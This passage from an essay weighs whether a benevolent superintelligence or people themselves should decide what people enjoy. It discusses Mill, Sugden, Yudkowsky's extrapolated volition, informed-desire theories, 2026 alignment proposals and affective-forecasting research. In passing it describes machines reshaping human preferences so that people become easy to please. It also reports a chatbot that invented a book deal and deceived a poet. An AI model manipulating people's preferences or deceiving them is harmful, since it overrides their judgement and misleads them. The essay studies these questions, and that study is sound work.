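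Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the cheapest way to make billions of people happy is to make them easy to please. Since people adjust to their circumstances, a machine system could shape their tastes and expectations until almost anything satisfied them. It might instead fill the world with happy sages, if teaching people expensive tastes proved worth the cost. In both cases the system would decide what people enjoyed, which they compare to a government imposing a state religion.

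They expect few people to say yes, but they offer no survey, and the philosopher Peter Singer was tempted. He told them he was enough of a hedonist to regard democracy as only a means to an end. He thought the best possible happiness for all sentient beings forever would be worth more than democracy, if we could achieve it.

Mill also worried about uniformity. He argued that the same way of life can be healthy excitement for one person and a crushing burden for another, so people who all have to live alike will not get their fair share of happiness. A machine could avoid this by tailoring its plans to each person, as the Machines do for Ishtar and Ted. Uniformity is harder to avoid if the machine can change what people want and has only one measure of success, because it can then replace any taste that is difficult to satisfy. To protect variety, people therefore need some say over what their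 tastes become, as well as plans tailored to them.

A simpler reason to refuse to let machines decide is distrust. Mill wrote that a strong man of genius may point out the way, but that the power to compel others corrupts him. Even if a superintelligence could escape that corruption, people would have to be able to tell that it had. Replacing the ruler with a few rules does not remove the difficulty. *A free Utopia*, a LessWrong post, proposed a world in which AI police enforce four laws against harming or restricting others, and an AI recommends enjoyments to anyone who asks. A commenter pointed out that nothing restricts the police, who could stop everybody from talking if they reasoned that giving people information narrows what they are likely to do. The commenter also asked what would happen if human happiness needed a fifth law that the designer had forgotten.

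### Sugden's case for opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden gives a reason for leaving choices to people even if they choose badly. Many behavioural economists, who study the mistakes people make, want policy to give people what they would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner self whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. They see no good evidence that such a self exists.

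The main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. The manager wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's true preference. One way to look for that preference is to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may find no answer to whether the benefit or the enjoyment matters more, and then he makes no error by taking whichever food is in front. If so, Joe has no hidden preference for the manager to discover.

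Even a machine that could predict what Joe would take from any counter might be unable to determine what he really wanted, because there might be no answer. If it picked the fruit for him, it would be making a new decision on his behalf. The example does not show that such cases are common, and many mistakes are simpler. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden discusses a woman who picks a yellow box because she misremembers its contents, and he accepts that correcting her may be unobjectionable.

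Sugden proposes that economists should judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, whatever people turn out to want. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You know that a larger pension would be better, even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a world cruise, dementia care or finding homes for stray dogs. An adviser who recommends the larger pension does not have to decide what matters in your life. By the same reasoning, a benevolent AI could give people more resources and let them decide what is fun.

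Sugden's criterion counts any additional option as an improvement, which Yudkowsky denies in *Harmful Options*. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, Mitrouchev gives the example of Jane, who can have fruit or cake today but wants only fruit to be available tomorrow. Sugden's criterion ranks the menu with both above the fruit-only menu she prefers, so a principle meant to respect her choices conflicts with a choice she has made. Mitrouchev also doubts Sugden's replies to the worry that too many options overwhelm people. Comparison websites can help a traveller find a flight, for example, but there are now so many that the traveller has to choose between those too.

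Sugden concedes that his book says little about people who know they lack self-control, and that he may have been too casual in doubting that such people are common. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) call his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. The criterion seems more convincing for money, which people can leave unspent, than for a brain-editing kit that could ruin them after one lapse of self-control.

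### How Yudkowsky's arguments fit together

Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence withhold dangerous powers, but he also resents having others make decisions for him. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calls himself strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He pictures a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background, and disappearing when nobody needs it.

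These positions are compatible if the limits are general and fixed. He compares withholding dangerous powers to gravity, which is also his model for rules that people can learn and use. On this reading, the AI decides which powers are easy to get, and people decide what to do with their lives within those limits.

However, Yudkowsky says he must not build this preference into the AI, because it should follow everyone's considered views, not just his. If most people wanted close supervision, his design might provide it. Hanson objected that even this restraint reflects Yudkowsky's own idea of a good process, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

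Fixed rules also conflict with good judgement about individuals. An AI that knew everyone intimately could make exceptions for people who would use a dangerous power well. But people would then have a reason to plead with it, much as Yudkowsky expects them to pray to anything resembling a god.

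## The case for people choosing with machine help

An AI that knew everyone intimately could also leave its rules alone and help people choose well within them. This is appealing because it seems to combine the machine's knowledge with the person's authority. But "help" can mean very different things. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but a friend knows the diamond is in box B. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, or open both boxes and let him look. The friend could also give him B instead of A, destroy A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he takes more care next time.

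Fred gets the diamond in five of these six cases, but he knowingly chooses the box that holds it only in the first two. Machine help with enjoyment varies in the same way, from only answering questions to acting on a prediction of what a better-informed person would want.

### Answers, proposals and defaults

A machine that only answers questions decides very little. A person might ask it what it is like to spend a century shaping a landscape, then decide for themselves whether to try it. But they have to know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of landscape painting will not ask about it, however much they would have loved it.

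A machine can help people choose by proposing options. It might even propose a whole life for someone to accept or refuse, as one commenter thought had happened to Ishtar. Her consent means more if refusing is easy and she has some idea of the alternatives. If she accepts the first proposal because it sounds nice, she has considered only one of the enormous range of lives the machine searched.

Defaults go a step further, because they take effect unless the person objects. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea that institutions should choose defaults that benefit people and make it easy to opt out. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme and let anyone leave. One argument for this is that some default is unavoidable. Joe's cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, so it may as well be the fruit.

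People with firm preferences can change a default, but for people like Joe, who takes whatever is in front of him, the default largely determines what they get. The precaution that stops Ishtar from craving another cup of tea may be a default of this kind, but she could hardly opt out unless somebody had told her about it.

### Binding oneself in advance

People can also ask a machine to overrule them later. In Wright's *The Golden Age*, citizens can sign "werewolf contracts", which appoint a guardian to keep them away from addictions, bad dreams and harmful changes to their own minds, by force if necessary. In *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky wrote that one moment of weakness could ruin a person in that world. A reader complained that he had forgotten these contracts, and another commenter agreed, arguing that signing once protects a person from every later lapse.

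Someone else asked how appointing a guardian differed from placing restrictions on oneself. The first reader answered that nobody can predict which combinations of mental changes will turn out badly. A guardian can wait, look at the person's state of mind and circumstances, and then judge.

The contract is useful only if the person cannot cancel it during the lapse it was meant for, and one reader thought that in the novel they could. But a contract that nobody can ever cancel may keep people from changing when they should. The same reader mentioned Orpheus, the richest man in the novel, who altered his brain so that his values never change and is now as out of touch as a crusader in modern Rome.

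Another reader suggested a compromise in which edits to the mind could expire unless confirmed, just as Windows XP undid a change of screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirmed it. However, someone who had just edited themselves to want nothing but bliss would presumably confirm the edit, so the machine would have to restore the old mind before asking whether to keep the change.

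Self-binding gives Jane, who wants only fruit to be available tomorrow, what she asks for. It is less helpful to someone like the LessWrong commenter whose wishes about boredom reversed within a couple of years. A permanent contract signed in the first year would have held the commenter to wishes they no longer had. Contracts that expire, or that the person can cancel after a long delay, would reduce this risk but protect less well against a mistake that lasts for years.

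### What Fred would want if he knew more

At the far end of the range, the machine acts on Fred's extrapolated volition and never needs his agreement. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision and the wish for box B his volition. He argues that box A is no help to Fred, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and he will be disappointed when he opens box A and wish he had chosen B.

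With boxes, these reasons all support the same choice, but with enjoyment they can conflict. A climber may be cold and frightened for most of an expedition and glad of it for the rest of her life. A machine that extrapolates her wishes has to decide how much her enjoyment at the time and her later judgement each matter, or predict how she would decide.

Yudkowsky's AI would model Fred's mind and estimate what he would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of other people. For example, Fred may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

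The wish to be a better person is harder to handle. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder he has decided on.

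Three terms describe how far such a conclusion can be trusted:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable his wishes are. If there is a 30 per cent chance that he will want a banana tomorrow, his volition has some spread.
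- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain indignantly if he did not get one.

Fred's request for the wrong box is such a persuasive example because it involves a short distance and no muddle. Decisions about how to spend a century are likely to be much harder. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to need much stronger grounds for promoting something than for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant, wiser selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

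Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He came to see the rules about promoting and preventing as features of a pleasant world that people might choose, rather than as part of the AI's starting instructions. On LessWrong's reference page for *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that the AI should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolated wishes that agree. Where those wishes could develop in several directions, it should keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them.

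### Why the machine may overrule Fred but a friend may not

Yudkowsky does not want people to overrule each other based on guesses about what the other person would want. If someone hears a friend's argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A friend should act on such a guess only if the person would readily agree with it.

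Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful machine needs different precautions. If a genie explains why a wish is dangerous and Fred indignantly tells it to stop arguing, the genie would not be helping him by granting the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing them with a gun. The comparison is persuasive for fatal wishes, but much less so for a dull holiday, where Fred can find out for himself and loses a week if he is wrong.

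The proposal is also less personal than the example suggests. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to start from the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole, weighted by how strongly and clearly people held them. A muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He rejected starting with a separate AI policy for each individual because people could then never revise the rules for how those individuals interact. A collective process could later decide to follow each person's wishes separately, but he thought a system that began with separate policies could not later become collective.

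Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning. He thought they should develop their own philosophies rather than ask an oracle what they really think. This protects the habit of thinking for oneself that Mill valued, but it also leaves Fred no way to object if the AI is wrong about his wishes. The main safeguard Yudkowsky considered was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result before the AI started and answer yes or no. He was unsure whether the theory would require one. A single answer for all of humanity would do little for someone whose tastes the AI had misread.

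### Reading a person's values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that neither asking people what they want nor watching what they do is a reliable way to learn their preferences. They describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women for a few seconds and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him why, but in some trials they secretly gave him the other one. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Some praised a woman's smile after choosing a solemn face.

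In a more extreme example, surgeons had disconnected the two hemispheres of a patient's brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up and left. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the word, and he said he was leaving because he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires much as they infer other people's, and are often wrong.

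These experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it. They are weaker evidence that people do not know what they like, because judging a stranger's face at a glance is not much like judging the violin after years of playing it. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people like, since people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience can help. The brain seems to have at least two ways of valuing actions. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other predicts the results of actions and plans accordingly. If the planning system is more consistent, researchers might find stable values in it that aren't apparent from people's behaviour. Such a system would resemble the rational inner self that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt exists. Even if the planning system is real, it may contain no answer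 in cases like Joe's.

Extrapolation has advantages even without such a discovery. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. A machine that considered only her present desires would have to treat the craving as a reason to serve cake, while one that extrapolated could consider her wish to be rid of it. They also point out that extrapolation leaves room for values to improve. But they list many unanswered questions, including which method to use, whether different people's values would converge, and how much damage a slightly wrong extrapolation would do.

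### The well-informed stranger

Philosophers had developed a similar idea before Yudkowsky. Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without mistakes. This idealised self has to choose for the ordinary person, with that person's limits in mind. Someone who knew everything might want to work on a difficult mathematical problem, but that would be no reason for a person who could not understand the problem to take it up.

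Connie Rosati, another philosopher, objected that the adviser may still be a stranger. Norlin (1995) explains the argument in a review of Rosati's work. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and so may want her to be kinder. But if she has no empathy herself, she may see no reason to care what this imaginary person wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate does not have to order chocolate pie just because a version of them who loves chocolate would.

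Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. You can easily compare liquorice and peach ice cream, because tasting one does not change who you are. But a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity produce different kinds of people, and you may already have to be the right kind of person to fully appreciate either one. An adviser that could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

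David Sobel raised the related problem that an adviser with the same information may give different advice depending on the order in which it learned things. Suppose it is comparing life as a touring musician with life in a quiet village. The village may seem dull after the tours, but the tours may seem exhausting if it experiences the village first. The adviser could forget each life before it experiences the next, but it would eventually have to remember them together to compare them. Another suggestion is to imagine several copies of the person, each familiar with a different life, and have them vote. The result may then depend on the voting rules, which somebody else has to choose.

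Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the fully informed adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments do not affect more modest theories, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the version with a fully informed adviser against Rosati's complaint that it is based on a person's current motives and leaves out their ideals about who to become. He replies that those ideals are among the person's motives.

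This helps with the unkind woman if she wishes she were more sympathetic, but not if she is content as she is. The modest version seems safer for a machine that plans people's enjoyment. It is close to Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and under it the person can usually see that the advice addresses something they care about.

### Letting users set the goal

Two proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to AI systems that already exist or may soon. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research has focused on preventing harm and now also needs to help people live well. They compare this with medicine, in which doctors promote health as well as treat disease. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

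Laukkonen and colleagues think users and communities, rather than the AI, should decide what a good life is and choose the system's goals. Different communities may choose different goals. Some people may want a system that only follows instructions, while others may want one that helps them develop over many years. Laukkonen and colleagues call it "consented guidance" when a user authorises a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else sets or enforces those goals. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer, who uses legal knowledge to guide the client but leaves the final choice to them.

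They also distinguish their approach from Yudkowsky's by not assuming that extrapolating everyone's wishes would produce a single coherent result. They expect many people and institutions to keep pursuing different aims. To judge success, they would follow users for long periods and check whether the AI had helped them grow or made them dependent. One sign of good help would be a user completing a task and learning to do it alone.

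This puts users in charge of the goal, but other parts of the proposal give the system considerable power over how they pursue it. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, and memory systems to favour reflective values over impulsive requests. Suppose a man says in January that he wants to write a novel, then in June asks for an evening of silly videos. The system has to judge whether he is being weak or has sensibly changed his mind. If he cannot easily overrule it, the guidance he once consented to starts to resemble a werewolf contract, which he never agreed to.

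Developers also make many choices before any user arrives. The proposal recommends adding more examples of good conduct and ethical thought from different cultures to the training data, and somebody has to select them. The written rules that companies use also set a starting point for a model's behaviour. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the constitutional method associated with Anthropic, in which a model criticises and revises its answers against a charter of principles. Behavioural specifications such as OpenAI's combine general objectives, more specific rules and ways of resolving conflicts between them. Both kinds of document set defaults where users can change the resulting behaviour and fixed limits where they cannot.

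### Limiting how far the machine may change people

A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences could take the shortcut of changing them. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a powerful machine told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, if that were easier than satisfying the desires they already had. Yudkowsky's theory concerns what people would want after improvement, but a machine that talks to someone every day will also alter what they actually want. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran centre their proposal on controlling this influence, which they consider impossible to prevent.

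They use t for the time and describe the situation with five symbols. The state of the world is x, the person's preferences are θ (theta), and the person's beliefs about the world are b. The AI's action is a, and m is the way it presents things, such as the order of a menu. Together these determine what happens next, with some element of chance:

(x, θ, b) now, with a and m → (x, θ, b) at the next step

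Most AI training treats preferences as a fixed target outside the system, but what the AI does today affects what the person wants tomorrow. Preferences also have layers: passing urges, practical goals, a sense of identity, and lasting values.

The system is meant to maximise the person's true well-being over the whole period, which Kanwal and Tran write as R*. It cannot observe R* directly, so it maximises an estimate based on what the person says and does. It must do this within five limits on how it treats the person, called "meta-preferences". J is a total cost over the period, and ε is the largest cost allowed.

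| Meta-preference | What it requires | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference stays within a limit | J for conflict ≤ ε |
| Reflective endorsement | The person has little wish, at the end, that things had gone differently | J for regret ≤ ε |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy | Gap ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of the gaps ≤ B |
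| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences do not get worse | Expected error next ≤ error now |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | No formula |

To illustrate bounded influence, suppose a woman would want to read on 50 per cent of her evenings without the system's recommendations. After one, two and three weeks of recommendations, she wants to read on 48, 46 and 44 per cent. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, which add up to 12. The third week's gap would exceed a weekly limit (δ) of 5, and the total would exceed an overall limit (B) of 10.

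Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, however slowly the person got there. The limit on the total is stricter still, because a gap that stayed at 2 points would use up a budget of 10 in five weeks, even though the system had stopped moving her further from the baseline.

This could be a serious drawback for a machine that helps people have fun, because learning to love opera or chess is also a change in preferences. Whoever chooses the baseline decides how many new pleasures the machine may teach. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline need not always be minimal intervention, and that an educational system might instead be compared with a human tutor's influence. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention would be inadequate for someone with an addiction.

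Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because people give their final verdict using preferences that the system has helped to form. A machine could pass this test by making people easy to please, which is the outcome Frischmann and Selinger feared. Bounded influence is meant to prevent that, but how well it does so depends on the choice of δ, B and the baseline.

Kanwal and Tran selected the meta-preferences, which, despite their name, are not wishes that each user has expressed. They describe their selection as one possible set and leave the size of every limit open. Their formulas give the user no explicit veto. The framework mainly shows some decisions that designers of a helpful machine would otherwise make without saying so.

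### Who ranks the options

All these arrangements face the objection that whoever ranks the options partly makes the choice. Suppose Ishtar asks for an adventure and the Machines offer three out of several million. She chooses freely among the three, but the Machines have already rejected all the others. If they can also predict what she will pick from any menu, they can often steer her to a particular adventure by choosing which others to offer with it.

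Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, develops this objection for choices that shape a whole life. Ji borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it to mean facing a momentous and often irreversible choice as one's own, aware of the life not taken. She contrasted it with converting, which is being coerced into new values, and drifting, which is ending up somewhere through inertia. Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. For example, a system ranks careers and describes one as realistic, and the person applies for it. Nobody forced them and they had plenty of options, but the system had largely determined what seemed worth wanting.

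Ji gives the example of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance with a 30 per cent royalty, and told him where in his town to meet an agent. It had invented all of this. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation. The case shows how a machine can give someone an ambition as well as advice on achieving it, though because the chatbot deceived him, it is not evidence that honest rankings do similar harm.

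One reply is that no presentation is neutral. Kanwal and Tran argue that any design makes some actions easier and others harder, and this applies to a library or a friend's suggestions as much as to an AI. They are right, so refusing machine help would not free anyone from influence, but this does not show that all influence is equally acceptable. An AI may be able to predict which arrangement of options will make a particular person pick a particular one, while a librarian arranging shelves does not know this about each reader.

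A stronger reply is that the person can set the standard for the ranking. If Ishtar asks for the most frightening adventures first, the Machines carry out her decision when they sort the list. Anyone could test this by changing the request and checking whether the ranking changes to match. They could also change something that shouldn't matter, such as which adventures are cheapest to stage, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

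Ji would answer that this assumes she already knows what she wants. People making the largest decisions are often still working that out, partly through the machine's suggestions. Ji therefore wants AI systems to be honest about the limits of prediction and to fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances. When advice fails, she wants those responsible to acknowledge the alternatives it closed off and help repair the loss.

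People could also consult more than one adviser. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight, partly so that no single institution controls what counts as living well. If people saw rival rankings, they would realise that the first list was a matter of judgement, although a world with only one superintelligence could not offer truly independent rankings. For most everyday fun, Ishtar can check the list more simply by trying the adventure at the bottom and seeing whether she likes it, but this doesn't work for choices she can make only once.

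## How well people know what they will enjoy

When Ishtar can make a choice only once, she has to rely on a prediction of how the result will feel, which psychologists call an affective forecast. The critic in Armstrong's thread believed that people forecast badly, and in many experiments they do. But most of these experiments measure how far forecasts differ from what people later feel. Someone who expects too much of both a concert and a dinner can still choose the one they will enjoy more. The critic therefore needs evidence that people rank their options wrongly, which is harder to find.

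### Expecting too much

Much of the case against people's forecasts comes from the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked people to predict how they would feel after events such as a break-up, an election defeat or a decision about tenure (a permanent university post), and compared these predictions with how people felt after such events. Assistant professors expected the tenure decision to affect their happiness for several years, but former assistant professors who had won tenure were no happier than those who had not. Voters in an election for governor expected to be happier a month later if their candidate won, but by then supporters of both candidates were as happy as they had been before the vote.

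People tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect them, how long the effect will last, or both, which psychologists call the impact bias. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) collects examples from other researchers. People in California and the American Midwest rated their life satisfaction almost identically, at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points ahead. Kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but afterwards they reported a gain of 15. On a mood scale from −2 to +2, people on dialysis averaged 0.7 and healthy people 0.8, but the healthy people expected to average −0.4 if they were on dialysis.

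One cause of wrong predictions about happiness is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. A professor who imagines winning tenure does not imagine the overdue chapter or the dead car battery they will also have to deal with. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this explanation in *Focalism* (2000) on 88 student football fans a month or two before their universities played each other. About half the fans first estimated how they would spend a day shortly after the match, including classes, meals and studying. These fans predicted that a win or a loss would affect their happiness less over the following three days than the other fans did, but the two groups' forecasts for the day of the match did not differ.

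People also rarely foresee how well they will adapt to a setback by finding reasons to mind it less. Gilbert and colleagues call this immune neglect, because they compare the mind's defences against misery to an immune system. They expected it to distort forecasts of bad events but not good ones, since people do not usually argue themselves out of a pleasure. It therefore explains the dread of dialysis better than it explains excessive hopes for a holiday. Forecasts of pleasure can go wrong because of focalism, or because people picture the wrong event. Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone who imagines a lottery win as mansions and world travel, without the envious friends and late-night worries about tax.

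Gilbert and Wilson call it "miswanting" when people like or dislike something less than they thought they would. Despite the name, this includes people who wanted the right thing. The transplant patients miswanted because they gained 15 points instead of the 25 they expected, yet refusing the transplant would have been a mistake. Gilbert and Wilson do not claim that people are ignorant of what is pleasant. As Wilson and Gilbert (2005) put it, people know that a root beer will be nicer than a root canal.

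### Wanting what one does not enjoy

Other researchers have found cases in which people seem to want the less pleasant option. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman separated two meanings of "utility", economists' term for how much an outcome benefits someone. Decision utility is the weight a person gives an outcome when choosing. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels from moment to moment. Economists had often inferred utility from choices, so they could not identify cases in which a person chose what they enjoyed less.

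In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and three colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. Another trial lasted 30 seconds longer, during which the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When the students had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and take little account of how long it lasted. The Happier Lives Institute describes the same pattern in colonoscopy patients, who, just after the procedure, judged their total pain by its worst point and its last few minutes.

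This is an error if judged by experienced enjoyment, but the experimenters designed the two trials to produce it. Everyday options seldom differ only in a slightly milder ending. A person might also reasonably care about the memory, which lasts longer than the 30 seconds. The example is more worrying for repeated pleasures, because someone who chooses each year's holiday from memory could keep picking the trip with the best final evening.

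The neuroscientist Kent Berridge concluded from experiments on rats and mice that one brain system produces "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and another produces "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do, and Berridge used these reactions as a sign of pleasure. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar was put in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder to reach a sweet reward but showed no more pleasure when they ate it.

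Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction, in which cravings can grow while the drug gives no more pleasure than before. The distinction also weakens revealed preference as a guide to fun. If a man watches television every Saturday, his behaviour shows that he wants to, but he may not enjoy it much. For most people and most pleasures, though, wanting and liking go together. The experiments show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do when someone is choosing between a film and a walk.

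Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre (1989) gave 78 working adults pagers for a week and had them write down what they were doing and how they felt whenever the pager went off. They counted someone as being in "flow", a state of absorbed engagement, when both the challenge of the activity and the person's skill at it were above that person's average. About half the reports from work met this test, compared with fewer than a fifth of those from leisure. People in flow also felt better on most measures. Yet people were more likely at work than at leisure to wish they were doing something else.

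One reading is that people misjudge what is good for them and want idle evenings that they enjoy less than their jobs. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a good life needs challenge. But other explanations don't require people to be mistaken. They were more relaxed during leisure, and a tired person may need that more than another hour of absorbing work. They may also dislike having to do something, even when it absorbs them. And the averages don't show that a ninth hour of work would be better than the first hour of rest. To show that people are mistaken, researchers would have to change how they spend that hour and see whether they enjoy it more.

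### What the forecasting question asks

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the wording of researchers' questions had exaggerated the impact bias. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general". After the event, researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues thought that many people take the first question to mean how they will feel about the event, so their predictions and later reports describe different feelings.

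A study of the 2008 American presidential election analysed the answers of 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Three weeks before the vote, Obama's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 7.5 out of 9 if Obama won, and McCain's supporters predicted about 3. The predictions were almost the same whether the question was about happiness in general or about the result. After Obama won, students who rated their general happiness gave more moderate answers than they had predicted. Those who rated their feelings about the result came much closer to their predictions. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier. In a follow-up with other students, at least three-quarters of those who read the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

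Levine and colleagues then tried to remove the misunderstanding. Before an exam, students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after they got their grade. Among those who did worse than they expected, students given the usual wording had predicted an average of 4.4 out of 9 and later reported 6.4. Another group first answered two extra questions, which made it clear that "in general" meant their overall mood. In this group, students who did worse than they expected had predicted 5.4 and later reported 6.0. The extra questions removed about two-thirds of the error.

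People's forecasts of how they would feel about Obama's victory had a correlation of 0.89 with their later feelings, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is probably largely because Obama's supporters knew they would like the result and McCain's supporters knew they would not. When students predicted their feelings about an exam grade, the correlation was only 0.31, partly because a grade "lower than expected" could be anything from a slight disappointment to a fail.

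Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with almost 10,000 participants. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large error, when researchers asked later how they felt in general. The average error was 0.37 when researchers asked later how they felt about the event, and roughly zero when they asked about it immediately. Gilbert and Wilson objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. Their corrections raised the 0.37 average to 0.53 and the near-zero average to between 0.35 and 0.50.

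In reply, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of the corrections but agreed that people overestimate how much events will change their general mood. They added an experiment that shows how much timing matters. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted that the full article would make them feel bad, rating the feeling 4.9 out of 9. Others read the article and reported 4.3 immediately afterwards, which was not reliably different from the prediction. A third group read the article, then watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering, and reported 2.9.

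Both sides of the dispute over individual studies accept that people often misjudge whether a choice will make them happier for years, and this agreement matters more for fun than the dispute does. Someone moving to California for the sunshine, for example, wants to be happier even on days when they are not thinking about the weather. Choosing a concert is different, because the person mainly wants to know how it will feel to be there, and Levine's results suggest that people predict such feelings fairly well.

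### Wrong about the amount, right about the order

Suppose a woman predicts that she would rate a concert 80 out of 100 for enjoyment and a dinner 70, but she would actually rate them 60 and 50. Both forecasts are 20 points too high, which an experimenter would call a serious impact bias. She still makes the right choice by picking the concert, because she ranked the two correctly.

Her choice goes wrong only if the errors are unequal. Each forecast is the true enjoyment plus an error:

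forecast = enjoyment + error

Her forecast for the concert is 10 points higher than her forecast for the dinner, so the dinner is better only if her overestimate of the concert exceeds her overestimate of the dinner by more than 10 points. In the second of the table's three possibilities, she exaggerates how far each event will take her from her usual level of 50, and the actual difference between the two events is only a quarter of what she expected.

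| Type of error | Concert, forecast 80 | Dinner, forecast 70 | Does she choose well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20 points too high | 60 | 50 | Yes, by 10 points |
| Both exaggerated fourfold | 57.5 | 55 | Yes, by 2.5 points |
| Concert 25 too high, dinner 5 too high | 55 | 65 | No, she loses 10 points |

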